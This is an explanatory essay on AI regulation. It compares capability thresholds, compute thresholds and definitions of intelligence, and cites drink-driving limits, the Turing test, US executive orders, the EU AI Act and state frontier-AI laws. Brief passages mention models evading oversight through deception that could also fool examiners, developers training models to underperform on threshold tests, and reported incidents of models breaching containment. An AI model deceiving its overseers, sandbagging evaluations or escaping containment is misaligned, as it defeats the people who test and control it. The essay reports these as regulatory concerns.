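# Can AI regulation rest on measurable capability thresholds rather than definitions of intelligence?

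## What a legal threshold does and why intelligence has no agreed definition

A capability threshold is a condition in a law that imposes a duty once an AI system can do a specified task at a specified level. For example, a law might require outside audits of any system that scores above a set mark on a test of breaking into computer networks. Such rules appeal to lawmakers because they seem to need no definition of intelligence, which researchers have argued over for decades. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether these rules can avoid defining intelligence, and whether the available tests are good enough to base legal duties on.

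A legislator who wants the developers of dangerous AI systems to test them before release and report accidents has to specify which systems her bill covers. If she writes "dangerous AI systems", a developer can't tell from the text whether he has built one. If she writes "systems more intelligent than a person", he still can't tell, and he can also defend himself by disputing what intelligence means. So she looks for something an inspector could check, such as a test result, the amount of computing power used, or the size of the company. Any of these gives her a line she can enforce, though she still has to justify where she draws it.

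### Condition, duty, evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule. A regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Most areas of law have such rules. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets. Each rule has a condition (the revenue or the assets), a duty that depends on it, and some accepted evidence that the condition holds, such as a set of accounts.

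The alcohol limit for drivers works the same way. In every US state but Utah, the limit is a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08, meaning 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Drivers have a duty not to drive above it, and a breath or blood test provides the evidence. Under a "per se" law, the reading is enough to prove the violation, and nobody has to establish that the driver was unable to function, according to Temple University's *Blood Alcohol Content (BAC) Per Se Laws* (2019). Under a "presumptive" law, the reading only creates a presumption of impairment, which the driver can contest in court.

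A blood alcohol limit for drivers doesn't require a definition of drunkenness, but someone has to choose the number, and physiology doesn't supply it. In 1988 Congress ordered a study to determine the concentration at which a driver should count as under the influence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported in *Alcohol Limits for Drivers* (1991) that the evidence contains no such point. Driving skills worsen at any concentration above zero, and they worsen further, in more ways and in more people, as the concentration rises. The agency therefore relied partly on a judgement about institutions. After workshops with police, courts and community groups, it concluded that the system could absorb a limit of 0.08 with little trouble, while 0.04 or zero would meet with hesitant officials and worries about crowded courts. Truck and bus drivers already had a limit of 0.04, because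 their vehicles do more damage and some carry passengers.

The legal blood alcohol limit for drivers has changed repeatedly. Degutis, Sleet and colleagues (2014), in *CDC Grand Rounds*, trace it from 0.15 in Indiana in 1939, through 0.10 in the states that began lowering their limits in the 1960s, to 0.08 across the country by 2004. The move to 0.08 rested partly on evidence. In 1999 federal auditors found the case for it inconclusive, but a later review found that deaths fell by a median of 7% in states with the lower limit. Congress then threatened to withhold highway money from states that had not adopted it. The 7% figure is uncertain because, as Temple University notes, many states introduced other drink-driving laws at about the same time. Utah lowered its limit to 0.05 in 2018, and alcohol-related deaths there fell by more than in the six neighbouring states, according to a study by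 Kaigang Li, James Fell and colleagues that Elsevier summarised in *Utah’s Stricter 0.05 BAC Limit Significantly Reduces Drunk Driving Fatalities* (2026). Limits also differ between countries. *Impact of a New Law to Reduce the Legal Blood Alcohol Concentration Limit*, a 2017 study, lists 0.02 for Sweden and 0.03 for Japan.

Even with a shared way to measure alcohol, people still disagree about the legal limit for drivers, but they can compare crash statistics from before and after each change. A legislator drafting an AI bill also has to set a single threshold, although most risks rise continuously, and she has no equivalent of the breathalyser. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, and nobody has decades of accident records to compare with test scores.

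### Three jobs for a definition

Arguments about AI law tend to run together three different jobs.

A law can define "AI" to set its outer scope. The EU's AI Act, in *Article 3* as published by the European Commission, defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition doesn't refer to intelligence. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, does refer to human intellect. It defines AI as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning, reasoning and judgment, according to the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

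Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" in scope provisions at all. He says a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The existing definitions of AI cover far too much. For example, a game-playing program pursues goals but hardly needs regulation. Many definitions are also vague because they compare machines with human intelligence, whose meaning is disputed. He proposes that lawmakers instead name the sources of risk, such as particular techniques, uses and capabilities. The Korean wording is open to his criticism, but this probably matters less than one might fear because the same statute has a narrower category, "High-Impact AI", which depends on potential harm and on the field of use, such as drinking water, medical devices or loan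 decisions.

A second job of a legal threshold is to pick out a tier of advanced models that deserve heavier duties. American lawyers often call these "frontier models". The EU's legislators start with the "general-purpose AI model", which shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. They then single out models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so on a literal reading an unchanged model could fall below the threshold because its competitors improved. It also ranks models against each other rather than measuring how dangerous they are. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, came closer to specifying the danger by describing models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts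 make biological weapons.

Defining intelligence is a job for psychology, philosophy and computer science. A statute can set its scope or its tiers, well or badly, without defining intelligence. The complaint that nobody can define it therefore doesn't defeat AI regulation by itself. A critic would have to show that the scope or a tier depends on the disputed concept, perhaps through a phrase like "significant generality".

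### From computing power to capability to risk

Lawmakers usually define the advanced tier through a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. In AI law, the proxy is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model, which the developer knows roughly. This number stands in for capability because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. Capability in turn stands in for risk because more capable models can, other things being equal, do more harm.

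According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, definitions built on nested proxies are especially prone to drift from their purpose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the link from computation to capability weakens over time. Developers who know the threshold may also plan around it, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The link from capability to risk is also loose, because a very capable model might be demonstrably low-risk and because harm depends on who uses a model and for what.

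The closer a measure is to the harm, the later a regulator can use it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but can get test results only once the model exists and can learn its effect on the public only after release. A duty that must apply during training therefore can't depend on a test of the finished model.

The alcohol limit has the same structure. It uses the reading as a proxy for impairment, and impairment as a proxy for the risk of a crash. Researchers have tested that whole chain by comparing readings with actual crashes. A capability threshold for AI doesn't need a proxy for capability, but it still uses capability as a proxy for the risk of harm, and that link has the least evidence behind it.

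### Why nobody has agreed on a definition

People can agree on every fact about a set of programs and still disagree about which is the most intelligent. For example, one program might play chess better than any human but do nothing else. A second might handle a thousand office tasks, none of them brilliantly, and a third might start out knowing little but pick up an unfamiliar puzzle from two or three examples. Someone who measures task performance will rank the chess program first, someone who measures breadth will choose the office assistant, and someone who measures how efficiently a program learns will choose the puzzle-solver.

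*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes recent attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI, a label for AI with broadly human-level ability) as measuring different quantities, not as rival estimates of one quantity. About twenty years ago, a survey collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

More evidence about machines may not produce an agreed definition of intelligence. In 2023 a research team claimed to have seen "sparks" of general intelligence in one of the most advanced models of the day. According to Aguilera Briones's preprint, critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. The preprint draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that some concepts mix description with praise, so competent speakers go on applying them differently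 whatever the facts. "Intelligence" is plausibly such a concept, though this is one author's reading and a conventional definition could still be widely adopted some day. The episode is useful to legislators because the two sides mostly agreed on what the model could do, and a capability threshold assumes that such agreement is enough to regulate by.

### Turing's substitution

The idea of using a measurable test instead of a definition is older than the term "artificial intelligence". *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but declines to define "machine" or "think". Turing thought that if common usage fixed the meaning of these words, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and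 tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Anyone can count the wrong answers without having a view on what thought is.

Turing saw a weakness in replacing the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so different from what a person does that it loses the game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well. Losing would therefore prove little, even if winning counted for something. This is a problem for a law about danger, because a system can be dangerous without resembling a person. Schuett gives the autonomous vehicle as an example of what the test would miss, and adds that courts could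 hardly stage the game every time they had to decide whether a statute applied.

Machines can now pass the Turing test under some conditions. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes in which an interrogator messaged a person and an AI system side by side. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of that year, to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, dropped the time limit and got the opposite result, with only one participant mistaking the model for a person. They used the older GPT-4, so the difference can't be attributed to the time limit alone. Anyone who runs the test has to choose the time limit, the judges and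 the instructions, and at least the instructions can change whether the machine passes.

### What a test measures

In test design, the *construct* is the property that a test should capture but that no one can observe directly, in this case thinking. The *operationalisation* is the procedure someone chooses to make the construct observable, here a short typed conversation and a count of verdicts. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the procedure measures the construct and not something else.

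Jones and Bergen's results give good reason to doubt that the game measures thinking. The same model's success rate rose from 36% to 73% when its instructions changed, and a paragraph about slang is unlikely to have doubled its intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style or the flow of the conversation.

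But a test that is a poor measure of one construct can be a good measure of another. Jones and Bergen treat the game as fundamentally a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. The persona is not a flaw when measuring substitutability, since a fraudster would write one too. The 73% result could therefore be useful to a legislator worried about impersonation, but it would be of very little use to one who wanted to know whether GPT-4.5 thinks.

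Lawmakers and their advisers have drawn different conclusions from this. Some would base duties on what a system can do, because capability is more closely tied to harm than the resources used to build the system. Others would set thresholds for computing power or regulate the companies that build the largest models, because inspectors can check those more easily and sooner. Critics reply that choosing a test and a passing mark already means taking a side on the disputed concepts. Still others would define human-level or superhuman AI in the statute.

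## The case for regulating what a system can do

Advocates of capability thresholds argue that regulators should start from the harm they want to prevent. In their view, a regulator worried about hacking should find out whether a model can break into networks, and doesn't need to ask how much computing power went into it or whether it counts as intelligent. This position gained support in Washington in 2026, when the White House adopted a capability threshold and two think tanks called for one in federal law.

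### Dangerous abilities before general intelligence

A model can have a dangerous capability long before it matches people in every respect. According to Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their latest models to selected companies and organisations in spring 2026, because the models were so effective at attacking and defending computer systems that defenders needed time to patch. The federal government also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companies and the government could restrict access without first settling whether these models were generally intelligent.

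A law that took effect only when AI reached human level would also have a very uncertain starting date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. Either milestone could pass for "human-level AI", yet they are 69 years apart. Other forecasts are much earlier but also depend on the definition. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments tie their plans to observable events, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. They propose these events as triggers for rethinking policy, but a legislator could also use them to trigger legal duties.

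This argument is sound but incomplete, because a capability does not always lead to harm. The skill that helps an attacker find a security flaw also helps the system's owner find it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) treats hacking ability as a reason for early government review, but it also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to these models where appropriate. A capability threshold is therefore a better basis for requiring testing and reporting than for imposing a ban.

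### Scope that follows the source of risk

Schuett's proposal that laws name the sources of risk instead of "AI" leads to a similar conclusion. The capabilities Schuett has in mind are fairly modest. One is the ability to sense and manipulate physical surroundings, since only a machine with a body can injure someone directly. Another is making decisions without human involvement. A third is making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which separates a virtual assistant that can buy things from one that only sets birthday reminders. EU data protection law already uses the last two.

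Schuett then tests capability definitions against his own requirements. He finds them precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. He also finds that they cover both too much and too little. For example, industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but hardly anyone would regulate them alike. He therefore prefers to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems built with a particular kind of machine learning and used by police. His argument supports capability as one part of a definition much more than as the whole definition.

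His high mark for precision also depends heavily on his examples. A machine either can manipulate its surroundings or can't, whereas the abilities that worry people about advanced models vary by degree. A model might give a novice a little help with a pathogen or a great deal, so someone has to decide how much help is too much.

Schuett runs into a similar problem with AGI. He doubts that any definition of general intelligence would be precise enough for a statute, so he suggests that lawmakers define abilities that could lead to it, such as "recursive self-improvement". He defines this as an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively. Read literally, that covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

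### Executive Order 14110, clause by clause

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included a list of dangerous abilities in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the wording. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The definition first required a model to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns from data without labels supplied by people. The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts.

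The next condition, on capability, required the model to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A model also met this condition if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the condition by training the model to refuse dangerous requests if a user could easily undo that training. A further sentence covered models that reach users with technical safeguards against misuse.

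The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- Substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An evaluator would have to compare what novices can do with the model against what they can do without it.
- Enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. An evaluator can observe this more directly, by giving the model flawed software to attack, though "powerful" still needs a meaning.
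- Permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. This is probably the hardest to test, because a model that can deceive its overseers might also deceive its examiners.

None of the clauses sets a measurable capability threshold. The order left the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which developers had to report to the government. Until it did, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The capability clauses showed what the government was worried about, but a company had to count operations to find out whether it had to report.

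The definition also fits badly with the argument that danger lies in particular abilities. A small, specialised biology model could be very dangerous and still fall outside the definition because it has too few parameters or too narrow a range of uses. The placeholder threshold for biological data, a crude count of operations, could have covered such a model, so in this case it tracked the danger more closely than the list of abilities did.

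Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, acknowledge a similar gap in their own definition of frontier AI, which relies on general benchmarks. A system trained on certain kinds of data might score poorly on those benchmarks and still be dangerous in one area. They suggest that a rule could apply to any system that meets at least one of several thresholds, one for general capability and others for specific risks.

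### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on a theory

Capability thresholds also have a political attraction, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described long before anyone proposed them. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) argues that people who disagree about basic values can still make law because they often reach "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on a result and a modest reason for it, and leave the deeper theory alone. For example, people can accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and that it applies to a particular driver, without much of a theory of criminal punishment. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission couldn't agree on a ranking of crimes by how much punishment each deserves, and had no evidence linking detailed variations in sentences to deterrence, so they based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

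The same could work for AI. One legislator might think that language models only recombine human-written text, while another expects them to outsmart her within a few years. Both can vote for a duty to secure any model that can automate computer break-ins. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended this approach in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), hoping to unite researchers who study the present harms of AI with those who worry about its long-term risks. They think it suits cases where the disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. The dispute over intelligence looks intractable, and the problem seems urgent when developers hesitate to release their own models.

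But Sunstein also described agreements in which the parties settle on a general phrase and leave others to decide what it means. Legislators have created large agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and officials outside the bargain then had to work out what that meant. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome for AI policy. They contrast a certification scheme that names its safety tests with a promise that developers will act responsibly. They add that even a concrete agreement can be brittle, because the parties never explored why they agreed and so may not see where the agreement will break down.

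Executive Order 14409 relies more on a general phrase than on a measurable threshold. It tells the director of the National Security Agency to decide, with the help of classified benchmarks, when a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" make it a "covered frontier model". Developers who volunteer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects a definition to emerge from the classified process and warns that developers will have little ability to challenge a designation.

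The Trump administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported one exemption, for cheaper "open" models, which developers release for others to download and run. A low price doesn't make a model worse at hacking, so such an exemption would mean that coverage depends on more than capability.

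The order let the government act without a definition of intelligence, but it set only a procedure for choosing a threshold and left the threshold itself to be chosen in private.

Sunstein himself warned against making too much of such agreements. Everyone might understand a rule barring people under twenty from working, but the rule would still be unjust and inefficient. He was also writing mainly about judges, who have little time and no democratic mandate to impose a grand theory. Legislators may set theory aside if that helps them pass a bill, but on his account they are free to argue about it.

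### How long the line holds

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) describes two developments, besides more efficient training, that make a compute threshold a poorer measure of capability. Developers can "distil" a large model by training a smaller one to reproduce much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Newer "reasoning" models also do much of their computation when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) also argued that this second development threatens laws built around the scale of training. Either development can put two models with the same abilities on opposite sides of the threshold.

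A compute threshold can also come to cover too many models. No model on the market had exceeded 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose that threshold. The Center cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A threshold defined by ability still applies when the computing power needed to reach that ability changes. California's legislators tried to write one in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of "covered models". The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well, on commonly used benchmarks of general performance, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.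 If a developer reached that level in 2028 with a tenth of the computation, only the second clause would have covered the model.

The clause had its own problems. It permanently tied the law to the standard of 2024, so as ordinary models passed that standard, the law would have covered more and more of them, including many that nobody still considered advanced. The standard was also partly hypothetical. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to cross 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, so a court would have had to estimate how well a 2024 model trained with that much compute would have performed.

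Legislators dropped the performance clause for a different reason. Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version replaced the clause with a cost floor, covering only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The May text had covered any model that met either of its two conditions.

The cost floor made no difference at first, because a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million. But computing tends to get cheaper, so some very large training runs would eventually have cost less than that and fallen outside the bill. The performance clause would instead have brought in cheaper models over time, which is probably why people who worried about smaller developers preferred the floor. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency revise the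 number of operations from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million.

Another option is to define the threshold relative to the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. These definitions keep up with the technology, but they depend on its pace, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. If progress stopped for a year, hardly any model would meet the Forum's definition, however dangerous the existing ones were.

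Capability thresholds go out of date too. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), which comments on an early version of the California report, warns that any discrete, quantitative threshold is particularly likely to become obsolete. The danger of a capability also depends on the defences against it. Once software companies have fixed the flaws that a model can find, the same capability does less damage, and a sensible regulator would raise the threshold. She would be responding to a change in the danger, while a regulator using a compute threshold also has to keep up with engineering changes that may have nothing to do with the danger. This gives capability thresholds an advantage, though a smaller one than their advocates sometimes suggest.

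### Current proposals

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, develop a "dynamic" definition of frontier models. CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on the capabilities relevant to the risks that the laws address, and update it through a regular process. Part of the argument is that a threshold set too low makes developers of harmless models pay for audits and reports they don't need, while one set too high lets dangerous models escape the rules.

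Sexton similarly proposes a single national standard that would let officials, in coordination with CAISI, designate models by capability. He accepts training compute as a workable proxy for now, but expects the case for using capability to grow stronger as more models cross the existing thresholds. He points to the EU, where officials can already designate a model below the compute threshold because of what it can do. Several AI companies have also adopted their own capability thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks.

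Both think tanks propose who should set the threshold and on what basis, but neither names a test or a passing score, which is reasonable in a short policy paper. Even Brundage and colleagues, whose definition is based on performance, grant that proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for regulated companies.

### Testing comes after training

Nobody can test a model until it exists, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally, or have it stolen, before any capability threshold applied. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

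Advocates can reply that many of the harms they worry about can occur only once the public has access to a system. *Legal Considerations* accepts that a capability definition can still support rules that apply after training and before release. Executive Order 14409 covers roughly this period and also lets developers ask the government about models still under development. But the Congressional Research Service cautions that the order's review may be too short to identify the risks, and that major developers may decline to take part because the arrangement is voluntary.

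A law could also rely on a forecast of a model's capability. California's May 2024 clause applied to models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform at a certain level, so a developer could have known before training that the law would apply. But the clause based this forecast on "a quantity of computing power sufficiently large" to produce the expected performance. Relying on the forecast therefore brings back computing power, the proxy that the capability condition was supposed to replace.

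### Dangers nobody has listed

A list of dangerous abilities reflects what its writers were worried about at the time. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 measure only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not qualify. The 2023 order had a broader list, and the words "such as" left it open to additions. But with an open list, a developer has to guess what else might count.

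Broader testing can help uncover unknown dangers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended thorough risk assessments before deployment, partly to reduce the chance of deploying models with unknown dangerous abilities. These assessments would be informed by tests of dangerous capabilities and of how controllable a model is. A law must still specify which models need such an assessment, and a list of known dangers is a poor guide to which models have unknown ones.

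*Legal Considerations* describes a different kind of condition, an "epistemic element", which would cover models because regulators don't yet understand them. The precedent is the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a company can't manufacture a "new chemical substance" without a licence. A substance counts as new if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States. Under a similar rule for AI, an unfamiliar model would be regulated until officials knew enough about its abilities and risks. The threshold of 10^26 operations in the 2023 order already served this purpose in part. The most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25, so any model above the threshold would have used at least twice as many operations as any training run that regulators had seen.

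The chemical analogy fails when a rule has to define what counts as new. A chemist can establish whether two samples are the same substance, but AI developers revise their models all the time, and every revision is literally new, so the rule would have to say how much change matters. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, point to generic drugs as a possible template. A manufacturer who shows that a drug is similar enough to an approved one, in composition and risk, gets a less rigorous review. An AI developer might likewise get a lighter review by showing that a new model closely resembles a familiar one. Brundage and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains criteria for "similarly safe" models.

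A rule that applies only to unfamiliar models would also stop covering a model once officials understood it, even if they had learned that it could help a novice build a weapon. It would therefore work better to combine the two conditions, so that regulators test a model because it is unfamiliar and then use its measured abilities to decide which duties remain. They would still need an early sign that a model is unfamiliar, and the 2023 order used an unusually large training run as that sign.

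## The case for counting computing power or regulating companies instead

The legislatures that have passed laws on advanced AI have mostly chosen to count the resources that go into a model. California, New York and Illinois count the operations used in training and then look at the developer's revenue. The EU's AI Act refers to capabilities, but developers usually count operations to find out whether its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply. The appeal is mainly practical, since a developer can work out the number of operations before training starts and an inspector can check it without testing the model.

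### A first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this choice in detail. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, so it doesn't depend on how fast the computer runs. One NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 operations would take more than half a million of these chips running for a week, or fewer chips running for longer.

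Heim and Koessler's case starts with the idea that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More people will also rely on a more capable model, so its failures matter more. But a model's abilities can jump while its loss falls smoothly, and the link between capability and risk is even weaker. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

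They recommend compute anyway because it is easy to work with. A developer can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from records of hardware use. There is no standard way of counting it, but this matters little while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. If a disputed accounting rule keeps one model just under the threshold, its successor will probably be well over it.

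Developers have good commercial reasons to estimate accurately in advance how much computing power a training run will use, since a large run can tie up tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore use that estimate to require strong security during training, when a capability threshold can't yet apply.

Outsiders can also check how much computing power a developer has used. A company that rents out computing power can confirm a customer's usage without seeing the customer's data or model design. Checking a claim about a model's abilities takes much more access, and the regulator may have to repeat the tests.

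A compute threshold is also harder to evade than a capability threshold. With a given set of methods, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, with less of the ability that worried the regulator. To stay below a test score, a developer could pick favourable tests, or train the model to do badly on the test that counts while keeping the underlying skill. Even honest evaluators find it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a small change in the wording of a question can change the model's answer.

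Compute tracks money too. Ten times as many operations cost roughly ten times as much, so a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out the few models worth a closer look. They argue that a cruder measure should trigger lighter and more reversible duties. Developers who cross the threshold should notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. They should perhaps also take precautions, such as guarding the model against theft, but the test results would determine which ones they have to keep, and they could drop them all if the model proves harmless. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar filter. It requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not anyone has shown that a particular platform does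 harm.

So the defenders of compute thresholds don't necessarily reject capability thresholds. Heim and Koessler want both, with compute first.

### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses something close to this two-stage design. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

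According to the European Commission, a developer can rebut the presumption with evidence that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but the duties apply in the meantime. Evidence of good safeguards generally isn't enough, because safeguards only reduce a risk that the model still presents.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, though Heim and Koessler find it unclear what "equivalent" means. Under Annex XIII of the Act, the criteria the Commission must consider include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the model's capabilities and autonomy, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed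 to have a high impact on the EU market.

The Commission also uses compute to clarify an even vaguer term. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality", which developers have no clear way to measure. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test is only an indication, since a model above the threshold may exceptionally lack generality and one below it may have it. The disputed concept remains in the law, but most developers can rely on the compute threshold.

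Counting operations also requires a rule for when a revised model becomes a new one. The Commission has found no good boundary between minor and major changes. For now, if a developer derives several versions from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training), the Commission treats them all as one model. A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. As a rough guide, the Commission considers a change significant if it took more than a third of the original training compute.

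The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, and by the summer of 2025 the EU was under pressure to revise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission still hadn't committed to one in April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

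Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). By late November, the Commission's AI Office had taken its first enforcement actions. It had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

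### Three state laws and a federal bill

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets a computing threshold ten times higher than the EU's and also considers the developer's revenue. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer" and has some duties under the law. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

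New York's RAISE Act, which legislators overhauled in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' definitions "materially identical", so Skadden may be describing the earlier version of New York's law.

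Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027. Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signing, shows how the two conditions work together. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers must write and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", and hire an auditor each year to check their compliance. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could, in one of several listed ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

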